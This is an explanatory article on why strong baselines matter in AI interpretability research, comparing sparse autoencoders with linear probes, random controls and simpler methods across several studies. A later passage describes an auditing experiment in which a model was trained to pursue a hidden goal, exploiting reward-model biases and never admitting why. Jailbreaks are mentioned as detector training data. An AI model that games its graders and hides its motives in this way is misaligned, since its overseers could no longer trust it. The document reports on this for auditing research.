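# Strong baselines in AI safety and interpretability papers: why they are neglected and what is done to require them

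## What is a baseline, and what makes one strong?

In machine learning, a baseline is a simpler or established method that researchers compare with a new method on the same task. A strong baseline is well chosen, properly tuned and given resources comparable to the new method's.

Baselines have become a source of complaint in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, and especially in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists missing baselines among its standing problems. Researchers claim that a new tool makes a model easier to understand, but often don't check whether random activations or single neurons would work as well. The complaint grew stronger in 2025, when several teams found that simple methods matched or beat the sparse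 autoencoder, then the field's most popular tool.

### The methods that recur

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Most interpretability methods read or change these activations. The two standard ways of controlling a model don't directly read or change them.

Prompting means writing an instruction into the model's input. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares most of these methods, used a language model to write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it computes. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged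 and trains a small set of added ones, which takes far fewer computing resources.

A linear probe reads activations. It is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation list h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the label. Probe accuracy alone does not show whether the model uses that information.

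Difference in means is cruder still. Take the average activation on positive examples and subtract the average on negative ones:

w = (1/N⁺) Σ h⁺ − (1/N⁻) Σ h⁻

N⁺ and N⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative activations. Computing w, a direction in the space of activations, takes only two averages and a subtraction, with no optimisation. To detect a concept, researchers compute h · w and check how large it is. To steer the model, they add the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. Setting α too high makes the text worse. With every steering method that Wu and colleagues tried, stronger steering made the model follow its instructions less well.

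Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the harder problem of finding which parts to break a network into. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guess. Individual neurons are hard to use as the parts because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction and adding up the directions for the few concepts present in a given input. An SAE is meant to recover the separate directions from their sum.

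It has two halves. The encoder E turns the activation list h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Each entry of z is a latent, with its own direction in the decoder, and the hope is that each latent corresponds to one human concept. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in z, which makes z sparse by pushing most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and allowed between 80 and 320 latents to be active at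 a time.

Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should find. They then inspect the texts on which a latent is most active and name the latent, often with a language model's help. The main attraction of SAEs is that they might find a concept nobody had thought of, whereas a probe or a difference in means requires someone to have thought of the concept and collected examples of it.

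### Controls, ablations and upper bounds

Papers contain several kinds of comparison that are easy to confuse with a baseline. One is a control condition, a version of the experiment in which the component thought to produce the effect is removed or randomised. In a drug trial, the sugar pill is a control, used to test whether the active ingredient does anything. The baseline is the best existing drug, because comparing the new drug with it shows doctors whether to switch.

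Hewitt and Liang introduced a control for probes in 2019 that Barez and colleagues recommend as standard practice. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, then subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the true labels. If the difference is small, the original score may come more from the probe's ability to memorise than from anything in the model. For SAEs, one control is to freeze the decoder's directions at random values and train everything else as usual. If the learned directions matter, the score should drop.

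In an ablation, researchers rerun their own method without one of its components to learn whether that component helps. (Interpretability researchers also use the word for deleting part of a model's activations to see what changes.) Ablations can show that every component of a method helps without showing whether the method beats a probe.

An upper-bound reference shows how much room for improvement there is. Loss recovery, a common measure for SAEs, has one built in. Researchers replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, measure how badly the model now predicts text (its loss L), and compute

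(L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

The untouched model scores 1, and the model with those activations removed scores 0. A reconstruction that scores near 1 preserves nearly everything the model needs for prediction, and one that scores near 0 is hardly better than removing the activations.

### Four ways to be weak

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) defines a weak baseline as one whose performance the comparison underestimates. The crudest of the four ways this can happen is to leave the baseline out, which leaves readers to guess how a simple method would have done.

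A paper can also include a baseline but choose a poor one. *NIPS* (2018), a systematic review of papers from the machine-learning conference of that name, found broad agreement that authors should compare against representative methods, but only vague agreement on which methods those are. Its reviewers disagreed fairly often about whether a given paper had done so. In a clearer case, McGreivy and Hakim, who study machine learning for the equations of fluid flow, found a paper that used a two-dimensional program as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem.

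A baseline is under-tuned when it is the right method but its hyperparameters are poorly chosen. Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must pick before training starts, and the choice can change scores considerably. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) describes the typical case, in which researchers search systematically for the best settings for their own method and run everyone else's on the defaults. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, likewise warns about baselines that did not go through the same selection procedure as the new model.

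Finally, the baseline may get less data or less computation than the new method. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the simple methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, while the SAEs had already been trained without labels. To make the comparison fairer, the team also ran a version that used the labelled examples to choose which SAE latent to use. McGreivy and Hakim found papers that reported large speed-ups after comparing a fast, less accurate neural network with a slow, highly accurate conventional solver. But the conventional solver can itself run orders of magnitude faster when set to a lower accuracy. Their rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.

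Of the 76 papers in a fluid dynamics review that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 had used a weak baseline. The reviewers then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won seven. These percentages may not carry over to AI safety, which is a very different field. But most of the claims in fluid dynamics rested on a poor comparison even though anyone can measure both accuracy and running time there.

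### An invented example

In a made-up example, a team builds a detector for harmful requests to a chatbot. It runs the chatbot's activations through an SAE and feeds the latents to a small classifier. The test set has 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, so random guessing would score 50%. The team also trains a linear probe on the raw activations, once with default settings and once with careful tuning. As a control, it gives the classifier random features in place of the SAE's latents.

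| Method (invented figures) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New SAE-based detector | 93% |
| Linear probe, untuned | 88% |
| Linear probe, tuned | 94% |
| Same classifier on random features (control) | 85% |

The team could publish almost any selection of these rows without writing a false sentence. If they published only the top row, they would report a detector that is right 93% of the time, and readers couldn't tell whether the SAE was needed. If they added the untuned probe, they could report a success, because the new method makes 70 mistakes and the probe makes 120.

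The detector's advantage disappears when the baseline is the tuned probe, which makes 60 mistakes to the detector's 70. A difference of ten requests in a thousand could easily be luck, so the result is best read as a tie. Most engineers would then choose the probe, because it needs no SAE.

The SAE's 93% is 43 points better than a coin toss. The control, which uses random features, already gains 35 of those points, so the features the SAE learned add 8. On these figures, the learned features carry information about harm that random ones miss, but a tuned probe does at least as well without them.

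The selection most likely to mislead includes only the detector, the untuned probe and the control. Its conclusion is wrong, but it looks careful because the detector beats both a baseline and a control.

### Why it matters more in interpretability

The invented detector had a great advantage because somebody had labelled the thousand requests. Most of machine learning also has correct answers to score against, so a score of 93% is informative even without a baseline.

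Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a network's internals against a known correct answer. Wu and colleagues note that for SAEs, there is no list of the model's true features to compare the latents with. Researchers therefore rely on indirect scores, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how sensible its latents look, and a poor explanation can do well on these. Korznikov and colleagues showed this using artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point from about 20 of them. When some directions were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in real models, each of the four SAE designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of the four found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best found 43%. On a real language model, researchers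 could have measured the variation explained but not the share of true directions found.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an even starker example from physics. A common test of a simplified model of a physical system is whether it correctly predicts its own future. A "model" that maps every state of the system to zero always predicts zero, and is always right because its future states are also zero. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem.

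The same work examined a common method of naming SAE latents by the token that follows unusually often when the latent is active. The method correctly rejected all 16 meaningless features used as controls. But when the experimenters removed the accepted latents from the model's activations, only 45% of those they could evaluate had the specific effect on predictions that their names implied. The figure was 0.5% for comparison latents matched on activity. The names were therefore informative, but more than half of those evaluated lacked this support, which the controls alone would not have revealed.

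*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper, takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found activity related to social emotions. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the model has learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

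The paper attributes part of the problem to several incompatible explanations fitting the same network equally well. Sometimes there is too little data to choose between them. In other cases the network contains several redundant pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, and an experimenter who finds one may mistake it for the whole mechanism. As a first defence, the paper proposes running every method on a copy of the network with randomised weights to see whether the finding survives. Such copies are easy to make, but the paper considers this a weak test, because a finding can pass it and still be only one of many explanations that fit.

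## What happened when sparse autoencoders were tested against simple methods?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because the early ones seemed to work. In 2023, two teams trained SAEs on small language models and found latents that responded to recognisable things, such as Arabic text, DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and, by amplifying it, made a chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge. Many researchers hoped that they could eventually use better SAEs to list the true concepts inside a model.

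With no such list to check against, researchers mostly judged SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active at once. A new design counted as an advance if it reconstructed the activations more accurately at the same L0. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) list eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, but identify only three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. In one, deleting SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (programmers' search patterns) when labelled data were scarce. Each of the three was a close study of a single example, and some had better baselines than others.

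### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into SAEs and had released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of them. In a March 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs are going to help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already make something new possible on an easier problem. To test whether their work on SAEs was proving useful, they chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. This is a downstream task, meaning one that people can state without mentioning interpretability.

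The researchers cared most about out-of-distribution (OOD) requests, which come from different sources than the training examples, because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. A linear probe can use every number in the activation list, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few latents is less likely to do this, provided the latents correspond to real concepts.

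The probes read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For training, the team took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in that text. A request kept its "harmful" label even if the jailbreak worked. The OOD set came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that the probes had never seen. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for OOD testing.

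The team scored each detector by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. A single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Probes on a moderate number of latents, around 20, were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

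The team also tried several ways of fine-tuning Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on real conversations, because these SAEs had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so the SAEs still did worse even though they received most of the extra tuning in this comparison.

Part of the loss came from the SAE itself. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did only 0.0018 worse than a probe trained on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 worse on the OOD set. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the OOD gap to 0.039. The probe on the reconstruction could use all the latents at once, so a shortage of latents can't explain the gap. The reconstruction was missing some information about harmful intent, which mattered mostly on unfamiliar requests.

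The team couldn't separate other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or it may be such a combination, but current SAEs may learn those concepts badly. The task also limited what the experiment could find, because a baseline score of 0.999 left an SAE almost no room to do better.

SAEs did help find flaws in the data. While looking at which latents best separated harmful from harmless requests, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless dataset included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. They note that the cleaning also helped the linear probe, which would probably have learned the same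 shortcuts and then done worse on the out-of-distribution set. Given more time, they thought, they could plausibly have found the flaws without SAEs.

The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They wouldn't have changed course on this result alone, but other groups were getting similar results at the same time, including Wu and colleagues on steering, and clear wins over baselines were rare. They did not call SAEs useless or tell others to stop working on them. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and said they might return to fundamental research if someone made progress on the main flaws. They also warned that their probing result may not hold for every out-of-distribution task.

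### A wider test, and simple substitutes

Kantamneni and colleagues' paper was one of the parallel results, and its scope is much broader. The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from easy ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. As baselines, the team trained five standard classifiers on raw activations, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), and tried ten settings for each. For the SAE probes, the team picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on those.

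The two studies are not independent, because they share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both mainly used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with another group's SAEs.

Their main test asks whether someone who already has the five baselines would gain by adding SAE probes:

gain = test AUC of best(baselines + SAE probes) − test AUC of best(baselines)

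The "best" method is the one with the highest AUC on validation data, which the researcher can see before choosing. Choosing by test score would be misleading because, with many SAEs and many tasks, some SAE probe will get the top test score by luck. The gain is negative when an SAE probe scores best on the validation data but worse on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the selection rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected this, since an SAE loses information and a linear probe with enough data doesn't need help. They hoped for better in four harder conditions:

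- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** positives made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
- **Label noise:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Covariate shift:** on eight tasks, they changed the test prompts, for example by translating them.

In the first two, adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of difficulty, though the rule chose them on as many as 40 tasks. In the other two, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both.

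One of the translated tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how an SAE probe can fail. In English, one latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms", but it was closer to a detector of the English wording than of the concept.

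The more surprising results concern interpretability, where SAEs were expected to do best. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. This led the researchers to discover a flaw in the dataset, which was that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary linear probe, a much simpler method, over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

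A grammar dataset called CoLA gave a partly similar result. An SAE latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences was active on many that the dataset labelled as grammatical, and most of these were ungrammatical. Logistic regression also found the bad labels. A vote by three language models disagreed with the dataset's labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. Measured against that vote, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall. The latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences, even though both methods had learned from the same faulty labels, but this advantage was found on one dataset.

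There was also an earlier positive result to explain. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat baselines at detecting biology-related misuse. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When the latter tried the Anthropic approach, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the linear probes were still reading only the last token. The researchers therefore built a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

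score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where a = softmax(x · q)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t, v is an ordinary set of probe weights, and q is a second set that determines how much each token counts. The softmax turns the scores x · q into positive weights that add up to 1. Once the baselines included this probe, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. More than half of the SAE's apparent wins had come from using the whole prompt, which doesn't require an SAE.

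In a blog post, Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, describe this as a pattern. They repeatedly found a promising SAE result, looked hard for a better baseline, and saw the advantage disappear, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also defend SAEs on a point that the AUC scores don't measure. The dataset faults were considerably easier to find with SAEs in practice, because public tools already let anyone look up what a latent responds to. They also suspect that their substitute would miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important pattern in the data, since a probe gives a single direction and an SAE gives many. They did not test either advantage, but a timed trial of people looking for dataset faults could measure both.

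Among the eight SAE designs the paper compared, newer ones were slightly better for probing than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. The field had measured progress by reconstruction, and more than a year of improvement on that measure had produced little or no noticeable improvement in probing.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that linear probes may also have an OOD weakness. Suppose that activations y come from a list of concepts z through a fixed linear map, y = Wz. If there are no more concepts than dimensions and W loses no information, any label that is linear in z is also linear in y, so a linear probe can find it. This guarantee fails when there are more concepts than dimensions, which is the situation SAEs are meant for. The paper trains a probe on data where concepts 1 and 2 occur together and where 2 and 3 do, then tests it on data where 1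 and 3 do. Linear probes and SAEs both fail this test. The paper's favoured remedy is to keep a learned dictionary but work out the active concepts from scratch for each input. This is a reason to keep studying sparse codes, but not a defence of SAEs as people use them now. Smith and colleagues' near-perfect probe doesn't refute the paper's finding, because they held out whole jailbreak styles and did not test new combinations of familiar ones.

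### SAEs with random parts

Both of those studies compared SAEs with a different method, but a 2026 ICML paper by Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with damaged copies of the same SAEs. Their experiments on artificial data also had an easier version, in which all 3,200 true directions were equally common and the SAE had exactly the right number of latents and the right sparsity. One design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. The other three explained about two-thirds of the variation but found almost none of the directions, and one found just 3. In the more realistic version, which mixed common and rare directions, nearly all the directions that SAEs found were among the most common. An SAE trained this way would be most likely to miss rare concepts, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

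The team trained SAEs on real models with one component held at or near random values. One version froze a random decoder, and another froze a random encoder, which fixes what each latent responds to. A third used a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

They scored the results on standard tests, including probing with the single best latent or the best five. Another test, causal editing, swaps latents between two inputs to change one fact without changing others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The scores below are for one popular SAE design on Gemma-2-2B with about 160 latents active.

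| Version of the SAE | Variation explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The random baselines scored 0.87 on this test and the trained SAEs scored 0.90. The team concludes that its baselines "match" trained SAEs on interpretability, on probing (0.69 against 0.72 for the SAEs) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). They attribute the probing scores to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

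"Match" is too strong for some of these results. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single random version in the table roughly matches the trained SAEs on both. The soft-frozen decoder also isn't very random. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which can be enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. When the team limited the turn to 18 degrees, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Across two models, several layers and three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training usually helps, but on these tests it helps much less than we would expect if the scores reflected the discovery of real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present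 the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that reading. Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, by rerunning them with different random seeds, following SAEs through training and trying some of the measures on artificial data with known features. Two failed badly. Scores on one fell as the SAE trained, and the other scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. The measure based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks was the most reliable. On the older single-latent probing test, which uses five datasets, Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues' gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is slightly smaller than that. They averaged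 over three runs, which reduces the noise, but the test is still poorly suited to showing that two kinds of SAE are equal.

### Where SAEs do better

Most of the failures so far have been in tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position*, which appeared at ICML in 2026, that in probing and steering the researcher starts with a concept, such as harmful intent, and tries to find or use it. Many good tools exist for that. In the successful uses of SAEs, the researcher doesn't know the concept beforehand and uses the method to discover it.

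Their main example is a study led by Movva on generating hypotheses from text. The researchers start with a collection of texts, such as news headlines, and a measure of how much engagement each one got. They train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, select the latents that best predict engagement, and have a language model describe what each latent responds to. These descriptions serve as hypotheses, for instance that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The study compared this method with four baselines: the same procedure without the SAE, asking a language model directly for hypotheses, topic models, and counts of short phrases. The SAE method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

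An unreliable latent also does less harm here. A latent that misses a third of the relevant headlines is a poor detector, but the researchers can still get the right idea from it and then test that idea by labeling the headlines directly. Others have used the same approach to find differences between two versions of a model, and to find unsafe preferences in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, such as raters often choosing toxic replies.

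Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhyming couplets. A method closely related to SAEs showed that a "rabbit" concept was active before the model began the line ending in that word, which suggested that the model was planning ahead. Experiments that changed the activations confirmed this. Peng and colleagues describe no failed attempt to find this with a simpler method, so it is weaker evidence on baselines than the headline study.

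The split between known and unknown concepts fits Smith and colleagues' results, since their SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting harm but helped find a flaw that nobody had thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues' results fit it less well, because a linear probe also exposed unexpected flaws. Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs must do worse on known concepts, and they mention some newer positive results on such concepts.

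A more recent success comes from a task that is neither probing nor discovery. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, try to match items that mean the same thing in different formal systems, such as a theorem written for two different proof-checking programs. They run each item through a language model and an SAE, then weight every latent by its rarity:

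weight = log(N / (1 + n)), or zero if this is negative

N is the number of items and n is the number on which the latent is active. A latent that is active on every item gets no weight, and two items match if they share rare latents. Comparing items this way did better than comparing the raw activations on all 12 tasks on Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, and on all but one on Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful-intent probes had beaten SAEs on that same Gemma model and layer.

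Yang and colleagues also ran the controls that earlier SAE papers often lacked. Each score below is a mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct match, so a perfect score is 1.

| Matching task | Text only | Raw activations | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath (proofs) | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
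| Lean 4 to HOL Light (proofs) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Arabic to English terms | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, with the same weighting, did worse than the raw activations on every task. So the learned latents matter here, which Korznikov and colleagues had trouble showing with the standard tests. But without the weighting, the learned latents usually did worse than the raw activations too. The team also tried several ways of improving the raw activations, including a similar rarity weighting, but these still lost to the weighted latents on most tasks.

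The size of the SAE method's gain depends on the baseline. Its largest gain over raw activations, 0.45 on the Metamath task, shrinks to less than 0.05 against a comparison of the text alone, which uses no language model. The HOL Light gain holds up better, at about 0.16. Yang and colleagues also report results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained to retrieve matching texts. It beat the SAE method on eight of the comparisons, mostly in formal mathematics, where it scored between 0.97 and 0.99. They treat it as a reference rather than a fair competitor because it learned from matched pairs and may have seen these public datasets in training. This is reasonable for testing whether an SAE improves on the activations it reads, but someone who only wanted to match theorems would still use the retrieval model.

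## What follows when the simple method wins?

When a linear probe beats an SAE, someone choosing between them can use the probe, but someone deciding what to research next still has to work out why the SAE lost. The SAE may be a poor method, or the task may have been a poor test of it. Looking inside the model may also not be worth the trouble for problems of this kind, in which case a better SAE wouldn't help either.

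### The argument between Marks and Nanda

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, publicly debated this with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, after Smith and colleagues published their results on harmful requests. Nanda said that early hopes for SAEs had been very ambitious. People wanted them to find things nobody had thought to look for, to represent concepts crisply, and ideally to break activations down completely. He still thought SAEs were promising for finding the unexpected, and he thought the experiment had tested the other two hopes.

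Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, with nothing missing and every latent matching a human concept, a probe on a few of its latents might not do much better on OOD data than a dense probe, which reads all the activations. He thought the team had really tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good SAEs were, and he found the arguments for it somewhat weak.

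The question-mark latent from the team's own data shows why he might be right. Accidental patterns can also be clear concepts, so even a perfect SAE would have had a clean latent for question marks. A probe limited to a few latents could easily have picked it, since only the harmless requests included questions. The DeepMind team partly conceded the point in its original post, saying it was no longer sure that a probe built on an ideal SAE would generalise better than an ordinary linear one. Kantamneni and colleagues also allowed that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

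Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons. He also pointed to failed attempts at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), to the many technical flaws of SAEs, and to successes that seemed niche, contrived or limited to discovery. If SAEs were as good as people hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He defended the task on the grounds that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs. He would have been happy with an SAE that came close, but the size of the gap suggested to him that either harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or the SAEs were bad.

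Marks's objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence. A probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which could use every latent, also lost accuracy on unfamiliar requests. A perfect SAE has no reconstruction error, so the drop in accuracy counts against the SAEs the team had. But it doesn't follow that a perfect SAE would have beaten the simple method.

Marks accepted that poor reconstruction and blurry latents are reasons to think less of SAEs in particular. He said he would consider the experiment fair if a person read the latents and decided which ones the probe could use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on three tasks, with language models in place of the person. One model described the top eight latents for each task, and another ranked them by relevance and marked down the spurious ones. Using only the top-ranked latent raised OOD performance by 0.024 AUC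 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. The gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so choosing latents more sensibly did not solve the SAE probe's problem on these tasks, though three tasks are a small sample.

### Was the task easier, or is there less need for interpretability?

Marks also considers cases in which an SAE first looks like the best method for a task and somebody then finds a simple method that does as well. He concludes that the task was easier than people believed, so the SAE's success on it is weaker evidence that SAEs work. He also concludes that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than people believed, so the whole field matters less. How much weight to give each conclusion depends on the case, and he gives three examples.

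Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. The model had learned about invented biases in reward models, the automatic graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. It behaved as the graders supposedly liked, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and had learned never to admit why. Auditors could find the goal with an SAE, but semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline.

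Marks takes this almost entirely as a sign that there is less need for interpretability, because even without looking inside the model, people can understand training data better than he had realised. That conclusion is strongest for auditors at the company that trained the model, because an outside auditor with the model's weights but not its training data couldn't search the data.

An SAE latent led Kantamneni and colleagues to a spurious pattern of stray punctuation in their dataset of human and AI text, and an ordinary linear probe then exposed the same flaw. Marks considers this use of a probe arguably interpretability as well. Most of the credit therefore moves from SAEs to another interpretability method, which weakens the case for SAEs a good deal but hardly changes the case for the field. Subhash and Josh had first published the work under the title "SAE Probing: What is it good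 for? Absolutely something!" They withdrew that verdict after finding that logistic regression worked as well, even on the interpretability examples that had excited them most.

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues, used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, to train a probe to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the probe largely learned to detect gender. It scored only 63% on a test set where gender and profession were unrelated, while a probe trained on balanced data scored 93%.

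Their method, SHIFT, finds the SAE latents that most affect the classifier, has a person inspect them, and deletes those that look irrelevant to the task, which here were the ones about gender. With some retraining, it brought the score back to 93% without using any examples of male nurses or female professors.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* tried the much cruder method of deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training the probe as usual. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set and on whichever group did worst. The SHIFT scores are from before retraining.

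| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, deleting all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| SHIFT, deleting only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, deleting only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

The embedding is the model's first step, which turns each token into numbers before any context comes in, so latents there can only respond to individual tokens. Deleting just the ten embedding latents did nearly as well as deleting all 55. SHIFT was therefore probably removing gendered words indirectly.

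The crude method's win depends on the choice of layer. It scored 93.7% at layer 1, but SHIFT's probe read layer 4, where deleting words did slightly worse than SHIFT did even before retraining. Someone using the crude method would also need a reason to pick layer 1 without having seen the balanced test set.

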